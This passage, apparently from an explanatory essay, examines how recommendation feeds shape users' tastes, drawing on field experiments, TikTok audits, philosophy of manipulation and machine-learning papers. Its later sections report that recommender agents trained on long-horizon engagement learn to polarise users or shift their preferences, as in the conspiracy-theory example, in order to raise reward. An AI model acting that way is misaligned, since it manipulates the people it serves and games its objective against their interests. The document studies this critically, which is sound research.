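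Adding randomness to recommendations helps, but not in small amounts. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random error to the exact system's rankings, interests drifted faster, because the errors occasionally led the system to items that reinforced themselves more strongly than the ones it was already recommending. Only further increases in the error slowed the drift. Interests drifted most slowly when the system chose every item at random, though with a fixed set of items even that eventually led to extremes. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) reports a similarly uneven effect in a simulation, where a measure of how easily users can leave a bubble dropped slightly when 30% of the recommendations were random. At 80% to 90%, the systems performed much like one that chose entirely at random.

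The other remedy is a growing pool of items. A feed with a fixed pool must show at least one item endlessly, and if the user's interest in that item reinforces itself, it drifts without limit. With enough new items, the system can limit how often it shows each one. In the simulations, a learning system that always tried unseen items first stopped the drift even when the pool grew fairly slowly. One that explored less needed five new items at every step, as many as it showed. The two systems with perfect knowledge produced unlimited drift at every growth rate tested, because they had nothing to learn from trying new items.

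Even billions of videos don't solve this problem if the viewer's growing interest is in quarrels generally, because a new quarrel clip reinforces the same interest as the old ones. The pool of topics has to grow, and platforms gain new topics much more slowly than new videos.

Later models make different assumptions about how users' tastes change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) assumes that recommendations pull tastes towards what is recommended, while the system treats tastes as fixed. The system can polarise users more when it explores less and relies more on what it has already learned. Under some conditions it still learns the population's preferences correctly, so a system that predicts tastes accurately may also have changed them.

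None of this shows how fast real interests change. Jiang and colleagues used invented data, treated interests in different items as independent, and acknowledged that nobody can observe an interest directly. Their 5,000 steps could represent anything from a week of scrolling to a lifetime of it.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

Luo and colleagues provide unusually direct field evidence from the large Chinese short-video platform whose ranking system they describe. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers, in a friendly way, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder clips. The bonus ended once a clip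 appeared in the user's feed, so nobody received more than one boosted clip. The other 90% of users got the ordinary ranking.

The researchers followed 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign week, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, 2.18% would be a little over two minutes.

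Both figures are intention-to-treat estimates, which compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they saw a reminder. A reminder clip reached only 18.48% of the treatment group and 2.26% of the control group. For people who saw a reminder only because of their assignment, Luo and colleagues estimate increases of 92.85% in late-night use and 13.51% overall. The 92.85% figure compares these users' extra night use with average night use across the whole sample, about a third of whom never opened the app during those hours. Among people who already used the app at night, the proportional increase was probably smaller.

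The effect outlasted the campaign, so a test that ended with the campaign would have missed most of it. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week after the boost ended and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Overall use stayed just under 1% higher for six weeks, although some of those weekly estimates are only marginally significant. After that, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

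Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to latent demand. In their account, the ordinary ranking had shown some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. When these users responded to the boosted clip, the system updated its estimate of their tastes, and their feeds improved. Some of the evidence fits this account. The mix of recommended videos changed across 38 categories, and the categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans already saw often. The share of games, for example, rose by about 4% in relative terms, while the share of books fell by about 2%. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not select, did not change.

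Other evidence for the mechanism is weaker. The theory predicts the largest gains in celebrity content among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Celebrity entertainment also gained less than games. The ranking takes account of the time of day, so games may have gained partly because people were awake later and saw a different mix of content.

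People also became more likely to watch what the system recommended in almost every category, including ones unrelated to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better choices of video within each category, but they can't rule out that a friendly message from a star made people fonder of the app. They also didn't measure tastes independently. A user who discovers an old liking for celebrities would leave much the same log as one who acquires a new liking, so the experiment doesn't separate the evidence loop from the taste loop. Habit may also contribute, since someone who stays up late one week may find it harder to sleep the next.

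Users were assigned at random, so the campaign almost certainly increased use. The reason is less certain, and other studies need to replicate such a large effect from a single clip of under thirty seconds. The reminder may have worked as intended for some people. Among users who had not been on the app at night in the week before the campaign, the treatment group used it slightly less at night, though the difference was only marginally significant.

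### How strong the loops are in practice

Automated accounts can isolate the evidence loop because their interests are fixed. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers script the behaviour of such accounts and record what a platform shows them. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 of these accounts for up to 16 days in September 2025 and January 2026. A language model judged whether each video matched the account's interests. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account skipped it after a second or two.

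The researchers looked for three kinds of drift: towards the account's interests in general, towards a polarising topic rather than a harmless one, and towards one side of a dispute. The drift towards the account's general interests was strong. For accounts that began with an interest in both cooking and a polarising topic, the share of videos matching those interests quickly rose to about 70%. But nearly all of these were cooking videos, even after the accounts watched another 25 videos on their polarising topic.

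A second set of accounts began with only the polarising topic but watched cooking videos when they came up. There were eight accounts for each topic. In total, the US politics accounts received 5,117 videos about their topic, the flat-earth accounts 735, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate change accounts 6. Cooking gradually took over the feeds of the last three groups, but the balance between politics and cooking stayed roughly constant in the politics feeds.

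In the two-topic example, shares should stay where they are when click rates are equal and tastes are fixed. The TikTok accounts responded to cooking and to their polarising topic in almost the same way, except that they skipped videos that took the opposing side. Yet cooking still came to dominate their feeds, so something beyond the accounts' behaviour probably contributed, such as other users' responses, a shortage of videos or a deliberate policy by TikTok. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity explains all of it, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics.

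The audit found little drift towards either side of a dispute. Four accounts that watched both sides of US politics received mostly videos critical of conservatives, and the imbalance grew slightly, from −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means every video takes that side. Four accounts over about ten days of eventful news can't establish a general bias. The audit could detect changes in what TikTok shows a new, unusually consistent user, but not whether anyone's taste changed or anyone left TikTok.

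*PersonaAct* (2026), an audit that used simulated users with more varied behaviour, also found that exposure narrowed. The Chinese video site Bilibili showed new accounts fewer and fewer categories in each run of 50 videos as they kept watching.

Experiments with people can test whether exposure then changes minds. Liu, Hu and colleagues ran four, with 8,883 Americans in total, for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (PNAS, 2025). In three of them, participants used an imitation of YouTube and watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four recommendations. Some participants were shown two recommendations on the same side as the video they had just watched and two on the opposing side, while others were shown three on the same side and one on the opposing side.

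The slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos that people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Choosing at random from the slanted menus would also have produced a rise of about 12 points, so much of the change may reflect what was on offer. Opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most differences were indistinguishable from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, and it made no difference whether the videos became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

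This is good evidence against large, immediate effects. The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and they did detect the opening video's influence on some moderates. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average. A session that moved opinions by 0.01 would have gone undetected, yet 20 such sessions would add up to 0.2 if the effects accumulated without fading. The recommendations also responded only to the last video, not to each person's history, so the experiments tested a single step of the taste loop. Finally, the experiments measured political opinions, which may be harder to shift than a liking for quarrel clips.

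Evidence from longer studies is also mixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges increased how much balanced news people watched over time but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. They also cite an audit by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in which automated accounts began with the histories of real users and then switched to moderate videos. YouTube's recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extremist part of those histories. This counts against the idea that a narrowed feed stays narrow, but a script can switch to moderate videos more easily than a person whose taste has changed.

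Outside researchers may be unable to detect small, slow effects. Liu and colleagues struggled to recruit enough people even for sessions of this length, and they suspect they were near the limit of what survey companies can supply. A platform can easily reach enough people, as the sleep-reminder campaign shows. It could vary people's feeds at random for several months and then offer everyone the same selection of videos. If the groups chose differently, their tastes would have diverged. If they chose alike, the differences between their feeds would reflect only what the system had learned about them.

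## When influence on a preference is manipulation, and why clicks cannot show it

Critics usually charge that feeds manipulate their users, and that charge depends on how feeds change what people want, not just on whether they do. Suppose an experiment varied people's feeds for several months and found that clips of quarrels made people like quarrels more. The experiment would have measured an induced preference shift, but it would not have shown that anyone did anything wrong. Teachers and friends also change what people want, and most people are glad of it.

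### Manipulation and other kinds of influence

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement. A creator does this by cutting off every quarrel just before it ends, so that people stay for a second part they would not otherwise have chosen. Other kinds of influence can also get someone to watch one more video. Persuasion gives the viewer a reason to weigh, as when a caption says that the next lesson explains why loaves collapse. Education, such as the lesson itself, leaves the viewer better able to judge bread and videos about it. Coercion leaves people's judgement alone but removes every acceptable alternative, as when an employer makes staff watch a safety video or lose a day's pay. Mere exposure puts a video on the screen and lets the viewer decide what to think of it.

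The boundaries between these categories are unclear. For example, people often grow fonder of things they encounter repeatedly, so exposure alone can change a taste without supplying a reason.

Philosophers also disagree about what getting round someone's judgement involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, sorts most theories into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. None fits every ordinary case. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, guilt trips don't count. If any non-rational influence is enough, graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for an interview both count. Defining manipulation as trickery covers Iago's lies to Othello but not a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose aim is obvious. Defining it as pressure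 covers the nagging but not the lies. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no strict definition, only clearer and less clear examples.

### Four features of manipulation by software

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also leaves the definition of manipulation open. It separates four features that definitions combine in different ways: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

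A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. An incentive alone is not manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation also doesn't strictly require an incentive, since an untrained system could choose a manipulative series of videos by chance.

Requiring intent is meant to exclude accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if its behaviour makes sense as planning towards an objective, which doesn't imply that the system has a mind. One definition they discuss requires that the system had other options, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited. These conditions are hard to check without knowing how the system models the world, which outsiders can rarely see. A more practical test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system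 adapts to keep its influence. For example, a platform could always show some users the ending, so that cliff-hangers no longer work on them, then check whether the ranker switches to another hook. Any ranker that retrains on clicks would probably do so, so the test can indicate intent even when a system does little that resembles planning.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. The claim about coercion seems mistaken, because a parent who gives in to nagging knows what is happening and resents it but has not lost any options. Apps also nag people, with badges and reminders.

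Judging whether a feed has harmed someone requires comparing how they fared with how they would otherwise have fared. Comparing people with their earlier selves doesn't work, because people change anyway, and a good news feed should change what its readers believe. Any other comparison requires deciding which changes are for the worse, and Carroll and colleagues expect that decision to be politically fraught.

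*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The definition does not require a bad outcome. Susser and colleagues argue that secretly steering someone towards healthier food still harms them, because they end up acting for reasons they don't recognise as their own, though the benefit may sometimes outweigh that harm.

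A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so the claim that online manipulation reduces autonomy needs evidence. This seems right about feeds, since someone who wastes twenty minutes on cliff-hangers has not obviously lost the ability to run their own life.

### Whether a ranker can manipulate

If manipulation requires intention in the ordinary sense, a ranker can't manipulate anyone, although the people who built it might. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) that the influence need only be non-accidental. YouTube's recommender keeps people watching because it optimises for engagement, and this explains its influence even if nobody intended the effect on a particular viewer.

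Klenk has also described manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether a method reveals any reasons to the target. Ranking by engagement fits this description well, because the score adds up predicted reactions and ignores whether the viewer has good reason to watch. But the same score also recommends harmless videos, such as bread-baking lessons. Without a further condition about the effect on the viewer, the negligence view implies that almost everything in an engagement-ranked feed is manipulative.

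The creator who cuts the quarrel short intends to hook people but knows little about any particular viewer. The ranker has no intentions, but it has detailed evidence about each viewer and sends the clip to those it hooks. The interface starts the next clip before the viewer has decided whether to watch it. Susser and colleagues point out that people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it.

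The company that combines all this comes closest to being a manipulator. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that someone can manipulate without intending to, by pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means. A company fits that description if it wants longer sessions, learns that its ranker gets them through cliff-hangers, and changes nothing. Carroll and colleagues also insist that talking about a system's intent does not excuse its designers.

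### Adaptive preferences and three test cases

A feed can also change what people want by leaving things out. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to what is available without the person noticing. He distinguished them from "character planning", in which people deliberately shape their wants to fit their circumstances. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to injustice in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described badly malnourished women in rural India who did not think of their condition as unhealthy because they had known nothing else, so their lack of complaint was not evidence that they had enough to eat.

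A viewer whose feed has stopped showing bread lessons may say after a few months that they never cared much for baking, although nobody tricked or pressured them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious changes of preference interfere with autonomy, because people can't correctly understand why they want what they want. On that view, learning and character planning are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

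Three invented cases test these accounts. In one, a listener finds jazz tuneless, but it keeps appearing in their feed, and after three months they love it. The platform had an incentive to keep them listening, and they never knew why the jazz kept appearing. Few people would call this manipulation, so an incentive and some covertness are not enough to make influence manipulative. The listener can now hear how a soloist reworks a tune, which is a reason to like the music, and they could have skipped the jazz at any point. If the feed had meanwhile dropped every other kind of music, their contentment would look more like that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

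A slide into conspiracy videos is harder to classify. Each video offers what look like reasons, and its maker may sincerely believe them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of the trickery view disagree about such cases. Some say the influencer must regard the belief as faulty, and others say it only has to be faulty. The better argument for calling the slide manipulative is about how the videos are selected. If the viewer skips rebuttals and the ranker stops showing them, the viewer may believe they have looked into the question thoroughly after seeing only one side. They may also say the videos opened their eyes, so their approval doesn't show whether the feed manipulated them. Whether such slides are manipulative is separate from how often they happen. In the TikTok audit, cooking videos soon crowded out flat-earth ones.

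In the last case, a feed shows weight-loss videos to someone with an eating disorder. The viewer may know exactly what the app is doing, hate it, and still be unable to look away. Definitions that require covertness fit this case poorly because nothing important is hidden, yet the influence clearly bypasses the viewer's judgement. The philosopher Robert Noggle's theory can cover the case because it treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, and acting against one's own better judgement is one such mistake.

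The ranker may have learned only that people with this viewing history stop for before-and-after pictures, which hardly amounts to intending to exploit an illness. A company that secretly identified ill users and aimed the videos at them would clearly be manipulating them by Susser and colleagues' definition. Susser and colleagues condemn a similar hypothetical scheme, in which a psychiatrist's advertisements reach people suspected of having depression at the hours when they are thought to feel worst.

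### Why engagement can't clear a feed of manipulation

A platform facing this charge can point out that people watch the videos. The feedback loop undermines that defence:

1. Some content gets people to click or keep watching by getting round their judgement.
2. The ranker records this engagement and treats it as evidence of preference.
3. It therefore shows the viewer more of the same kind of content.
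4. With more opportunities to engage, the viewer engages more, and the exposure may also strengthen the taste.
5. The record now contains a long run of engagement, which seems to prove that the viewer wanted the content.

The argument does not show that popular content is manipulative. Its conclusion is that a long record of engagement is poor evidence either way, because evidence favours one explanation only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose that 80% of people who really want quarrel clips would watch fifty in a month, and so would 80% of people who are merely hooked. Learning that someone watched fifty then changes nothing:

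New odds of wanting = old odds × (80% ÷ 80%) = old odds

If 60% of the people who want the clips would watch that many, compared with 90% of those who are hooked, the record is evidence against the platform, because the odds that the viewer wanted the clips fall by a third. Nobody knows the real percentages, and a platform can't learn them from engagement alone.

The support for the first step is indirect. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. They also note that companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait down in their rankings, which suggests that the rankings had been favouring them. But they acknowledge that such posts may also spread because of social networks or supply and demand. Clickbait is the more convincing example, because a misleading headline gets clicks by promising something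 the article does not contain, whereas anger is sometimes a reasonable response to the news.

The loop can also break at the fourth step, when viewers get bored, tap "Not Interested" or delete the app. Otherwise, it can keep running as long as extra showings bring extra clicks, even if viewers' tastes don't change.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that engagement metrics, the usual measures of success, assign no value to changes in users' preferences. A system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still seem to perform well as long as the person stayed engaged.

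### Discovered and manufactured demand

The platform could reply that the user already had the interest and the feed only found it. Feeds do discover latent demand, and people are often grateful when they do. Manufactured demand, by contrast, is an interest the feed created by showing the content.

Economists had a similar argument about advertising. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1958 that businesses can't justify production by the wants it satisfies if their own advertising created those wants. Friedrich Hayek replied that people acquire nearly all their wants beyond the most basic ones from their surroundings, including their love of music and literature, and that this doesn't make those wants unimportant. His reply is a reason to respect the jazz listener's taste, but a weaker reason to respect what the viewer with an eating disorder wants, because that viewer objects to the want itself.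 So showing that a feed created a want does not prove manipulation, and a feed can also manipulate people through weaknesses they already had.

An engagement log can't establish whether a feed discovered a viewer's preference or created it. The log records how the viewer responded to January's clips in January and to June's clips in June. To find out which happened, a researcher would need to know how the same viewer would have responded to June's clips in January, before months of exposure.

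The sleep-reminder campaign, in which a clip telling people to go to bed led them to use the app more, shows how this affects the reading of real evidence. Luo and colleagues interpret the result as discovery, but their mathematical model assumes from the start that tastes are fixed. In the model, θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit a user and λ is the share that the feed supplies. The closer the two are, the more the user watches:

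Match = 1 − (θ − λ)²

In one of their numerical examples, θ is 0.9 and the feed's share rises from 0.5 to 0.85, which raises the match from 0.84 to almost 1. But if tastes can change, a very different user can produce the same match values. The table adds two intermediate steps and a second user, who initially wants hardly any celebrity content and whose taste then follows the feed.

| Celebrity share of feed (λ) | Taste if discovered (θ) | Taste if manufactured (θ) | Match in both cases |
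|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9975 |

The model predicts equal viewing for both users at every step. A real log contains more detail, and the second user would probably skip many celebrity clips at first. But those skips appear in the log only if the ranker has already shown the user enough celebrity clips, and under the theory of latent demand, it had shown too few.

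Luo and colleagues also tested whether the clips had simply worked as advertisements for celebrity content. The results support their claim that the recommender learned something from the campaign, but it would have adjusted its recommendations in the same way whether users already had the taste or had just acquired it.

Discovery is still the more plausible account of people's first response, since a single short clip is unlikely to create a strong taste. The altered feeds of the following weeks had more time to create one. Neither account easily explains why the gain faded. In the model, a recommender that has found a fixed taste should keep benefiting from it. Some of what the system learned may have reached the control group's feeds and narrowed the gap, though Luo and colleagues think this spillover was limited. They leave open whether the users were better off.

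### Evidence that could separate them

Randomised exposure is the most direct test of whether a feed changes what people choose. If randomly chosen listeners get extra jazz for three months, and then pick more of it than other listeners do from the same selection, the exposure must have caused the difference. But it might have done so by teaching people about a taste they already had. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a person whose tastes never change but who has to discover them through experience. After three months of extra jazz, that person would behave just like someone whose taste the feed had changed. The experiment also measures an average effect, so it can't show how the exposure affected any one listener.

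A platform could also leave some users with an unpersonalised feed and measure how their preferences develop. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* similarly proposes comparing how preferences change under a recommender with how they would have changed without it. Ashton and Franklin explain that in practice it used randomly chosen recommendations as the baseline, and they object that users may welcome a shift away from that baseline. Carroll and colleagues add that a feed in date order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all would be equally reasonable baselines, and that people might become more polarised without any recommender. So the comparison can show how much personalisation changes preferences, but not whether the change is good or bad.

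Following up with viewers after a break from one kind of content tests whether their preference for it depends on continued supply. Elster suggested that preferences people form through learning tend to survive a change in their options, while adaptive ones tend to reverse. If viewers spend two months without quarrel clips and then no longer want them, their earlier interest probably depended on the feed. But a sincere enthusiasm for jazz can also fade, and a preoccupation with weight that an app encouraged may last for years, so a lasting preference isn't necessarily one the person had before.

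None of these tests can show whether a change was welcome, so a platform would also have to ask users. It could tell them what their feed had shown them and how their behaviour had changed, then ask whether they approve. Ashton and Franklin imagine a system that infers that a user likes 1970s musicals and lets the user confirm or reject this. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. The answers can still mislead, because someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory will probably approve of having found it. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could also change people's wishes about their own preferences. It is also disputed whether the earlier or the later judgement should count.

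People can be mistaken about which part of a video they enjoy. Suppose every clip in a feed contains a quarrel and a joke. The viewer thinks the quarrel is worth 4 to them and the joke 2, but the quarrel is actually worth 2 and the joke 4. They expect each clip to be worth 6, and on average it is. In Della Lena and colleagues' model people learn only from surprises, so this viewer could watch thousands of clips without correcting the mistake, and would sincerely say they watch for the quarrels. A few quarrels without jokes, each worth 2 instead of the expected 4, would begin to correct it. Della Lena and colleagues also show that a platform can slow this learning without knowing anyone's tastes, by repeating the combinations people have already seen most often. It can speed up the learning by breaking those combinations apart.

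## When a ranking system gains by changing its users

A feed can change people even if nothing in its training rewards the change. A viewer might click on 13% of clips of quarrels and 12% of bread-baking lessons. A ranker that picks the video the viewer is more likely to click on would show quarrels. After ten of them, the viewer might like quarrels more and click on 20%. The ranker would have chosen quarrels even if the viewer's tastes had been fixed, so the change in taste is a by-product.

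Now suppose the viewer starts by clicking on only 10% of the quarrels, and everything else stays the same. Bread is the better choice for the next video, and 100 bread lessons bring 12 clicks on average. But 100 quarrels bring 19, because the viewer clicks on 10% of the first ten and 20% of the other ninety. If the viewer's tastes stayed fixed, 100 quarrels would bring only 10. In this case, training a ranker to collect as many clicks as possible over 100 videos rewards it for changing the viewer's tastes.

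Such a ranker needs no concept of taste. It only has to learn from its data that users shown quarrels early clicked more later. This influence is manipulation if it bypasses the viewer's judgement, but a ranker could gain just as much from influence that doesn't, such as leading someone to love jazz.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines such a shift as a change in the data a program receives that the program's own behaviour causes. In a feed, this can happen through the taste loop, when exposure alters what people click, or through the audience loop, when some kinds of user leave. The shift isn't always bad. A collision-warning system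 is meant to make drivers brake in time, which makes its predictions false. But Krueger and colleagues regard it as a form of cheating when a news recommender becomes more accurate by changing its users.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the program would not learn the rewarded behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a ranker scored only on the next click may never learn that driving away unpredictable users would raise its later scores. The researchers asked whether such incentives stay hidden when engineers change the training method but not the score.

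Researchers built two small tests. In one, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if its guess for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. In the other test, a program plays a game against its own past self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Its training counts only the current round, so it should never cooperate. If it does, it has responded to an incentive that its designers meant to hide.

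Ordinary learning programs almost always ignored the future payoff. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often gave up points now for points later, although nobody had changed the score. A copy that happened to make its own future easier did well when the copies were compared, so the method duplicated it.

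One program failed the game without any such selection. It used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The researchers set it to give future rewards no weight, yet in three of five runs it cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. Because the program usually repeated its previous action, the reward for past cooperation tended to arrive while it was cooperating again, and it attributed that reward to the current choice.

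Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Whenever it put an article at the top, the reader's interest in that topic rose, and readers of that type became more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60%. Below that, it caused less, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before it can benefit from its influence on readers.

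The experiment shows that the training method affects how far a recommender exploits whatever changeability its readers have. A company that tries several versions of its ranker for a few weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement is doing something close to population-based training by hand, so it could select for influence that none of its engineers intended. The experiment can't measure how changeable real readers are, because its simulated readers were built to change in every trial.

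Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, in which each program moves to a different copy of its environment after every step and so can't benefit from changes it has made. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training in the two tiny tests, but it did not work well in the simulated recommender.

### User tampering

A long-horizon ranker is built to look ahead, which Krueger and colleagues' programs were not supposed to do. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes how such a ranker might engage in "user tampering", which means manipulating people's opinions as part of a strategy to maximise long-term engagement.

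Engineers commonly describe such a recommender with a simple causal chain. The system looks at a user's recent clicks and makes a recommendation, the user responds, and the response determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students to show what this leaves out. Both students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but the student who cares about politics is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's interests. It also needs an arrow from every recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change them. That creates a second route to reward:

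Recommendation → hidden interests → later clicks → reward

A system that maximises long-term reward can gain by changing users' interests even though its data doesn't record them. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that engineers can't easily remove the link between interests and clicks by redesigning what the system records.

They then ran Q-learning on simulated users who received political content. The program consistently learned to polarise the users with its early recommendations and then serve content that matched their new opinions, which succeeded more reliably. Nobody had programmed this strategy. The simulation imitated a known cause of opinion change on social media, but it was far smaller than any real platform. A real ranker would have to find the same pattern in noisy data about people who differ in how easily they can be polarised, and whose opinions also respond to other things in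 their lives.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* simulates both a long-horizon ranker and a myopic one. The long-horizon ranker, trained by reinforcement learning, drove users' preferences towards a single point. The myopic ranker pushed them the same way, but less strongly. On the paper's measure of unwanted change, the long-horizon ranker did 35% worse. The paper suggests that a ranker gains more from some preferences than others because there may be more content to satisfy them, and because a strong preference leads to more engagement than a weak one.

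### A model in which the user's judgement can change

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which a single fixed function scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace that function with several, because a person may judge the same recommendation differently after months of using the system. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

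M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world, such as which videos a user has already seen. The state at step t is s_t.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, covers everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. At step t it is θ_t.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as the videos it could recommend. The action at step t is a_t.
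- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that action a_t leads to the next state of the world and the next cognitive state.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

A feed collects each click from the person as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, a ranker trained by reinforcement learning on engagement therefore maximises what they call real-time reward:

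U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. The problem is that the system's earlier actions help determine θ_t, the user preferences used for scoring at step t.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a system that always does nothing. A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, influences a person if their cognitive states develop differently under it than under inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This definition deliberately includes influence that is only a by-product, since accidental influence can also do harm.

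Their main example is a user called Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The state of the outside world never changes, so the scores depend only on Bob's cognitive state and the system's action:

| Bob's state when he scores the action | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
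|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

The first conspiracy recommendation scores −100 because the natural Bob judges it. After that, the influenced Bob judges each later one, and it scores 100.

| Horizon (H) | Total for always doing nothing | Total for always showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Compared with doing nothing, influencing Bob lowers the reward by 110 at the first step and raises it by 90 at every later one. Two later steps more than make up for the loss, so the best policy for any horizon of three or more steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The natural Bob would give ten steps of conspiracy content a total score of −1,000, but the system counts his score only for the first step because Bob's preferences have changed after that.

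One could defend influencing Bob on the grounds that he ends up satisfied, and a good recommender should satisfy people. That defence depends on how much his later judgement should count compared with his earlier one. But in another example from Carroll and colleagues, the system influences someone who would rather it didn't, both before and after the influence. Before, the person gives doing nothing a 5 and the influence a 0. Afterwards, they score everything 20 points higher, so doing nothing gets 25 and more influence gets 20.

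Over three steps, a system that does nothing collects 15. If it influences the person twice and then does nothing, it collects 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by putting the person into a state in which they give high scores, without having to offer anything they prefer. Engagement could work the same way. If anger made people click more on everything, a long-horizon ranker could gain by making them angry, even if they clicked more on bread lessons than on quarrels whether angry or calm.

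### When a long horizon makes influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case belongs to a wider pattern. Their Theorem 1 applies to a DR-MDP with a finite number of states and actions that meets four further conditions:

- The person has exactly two possible cognitive states, natural (θ_N) and influenced (θ_I), and starts in the natural one.
- Each action has a certain outcome, with no element of chance.
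- The person becomes influenced only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a state of the world that it can reach.
- Once influenced, the person can't go back.

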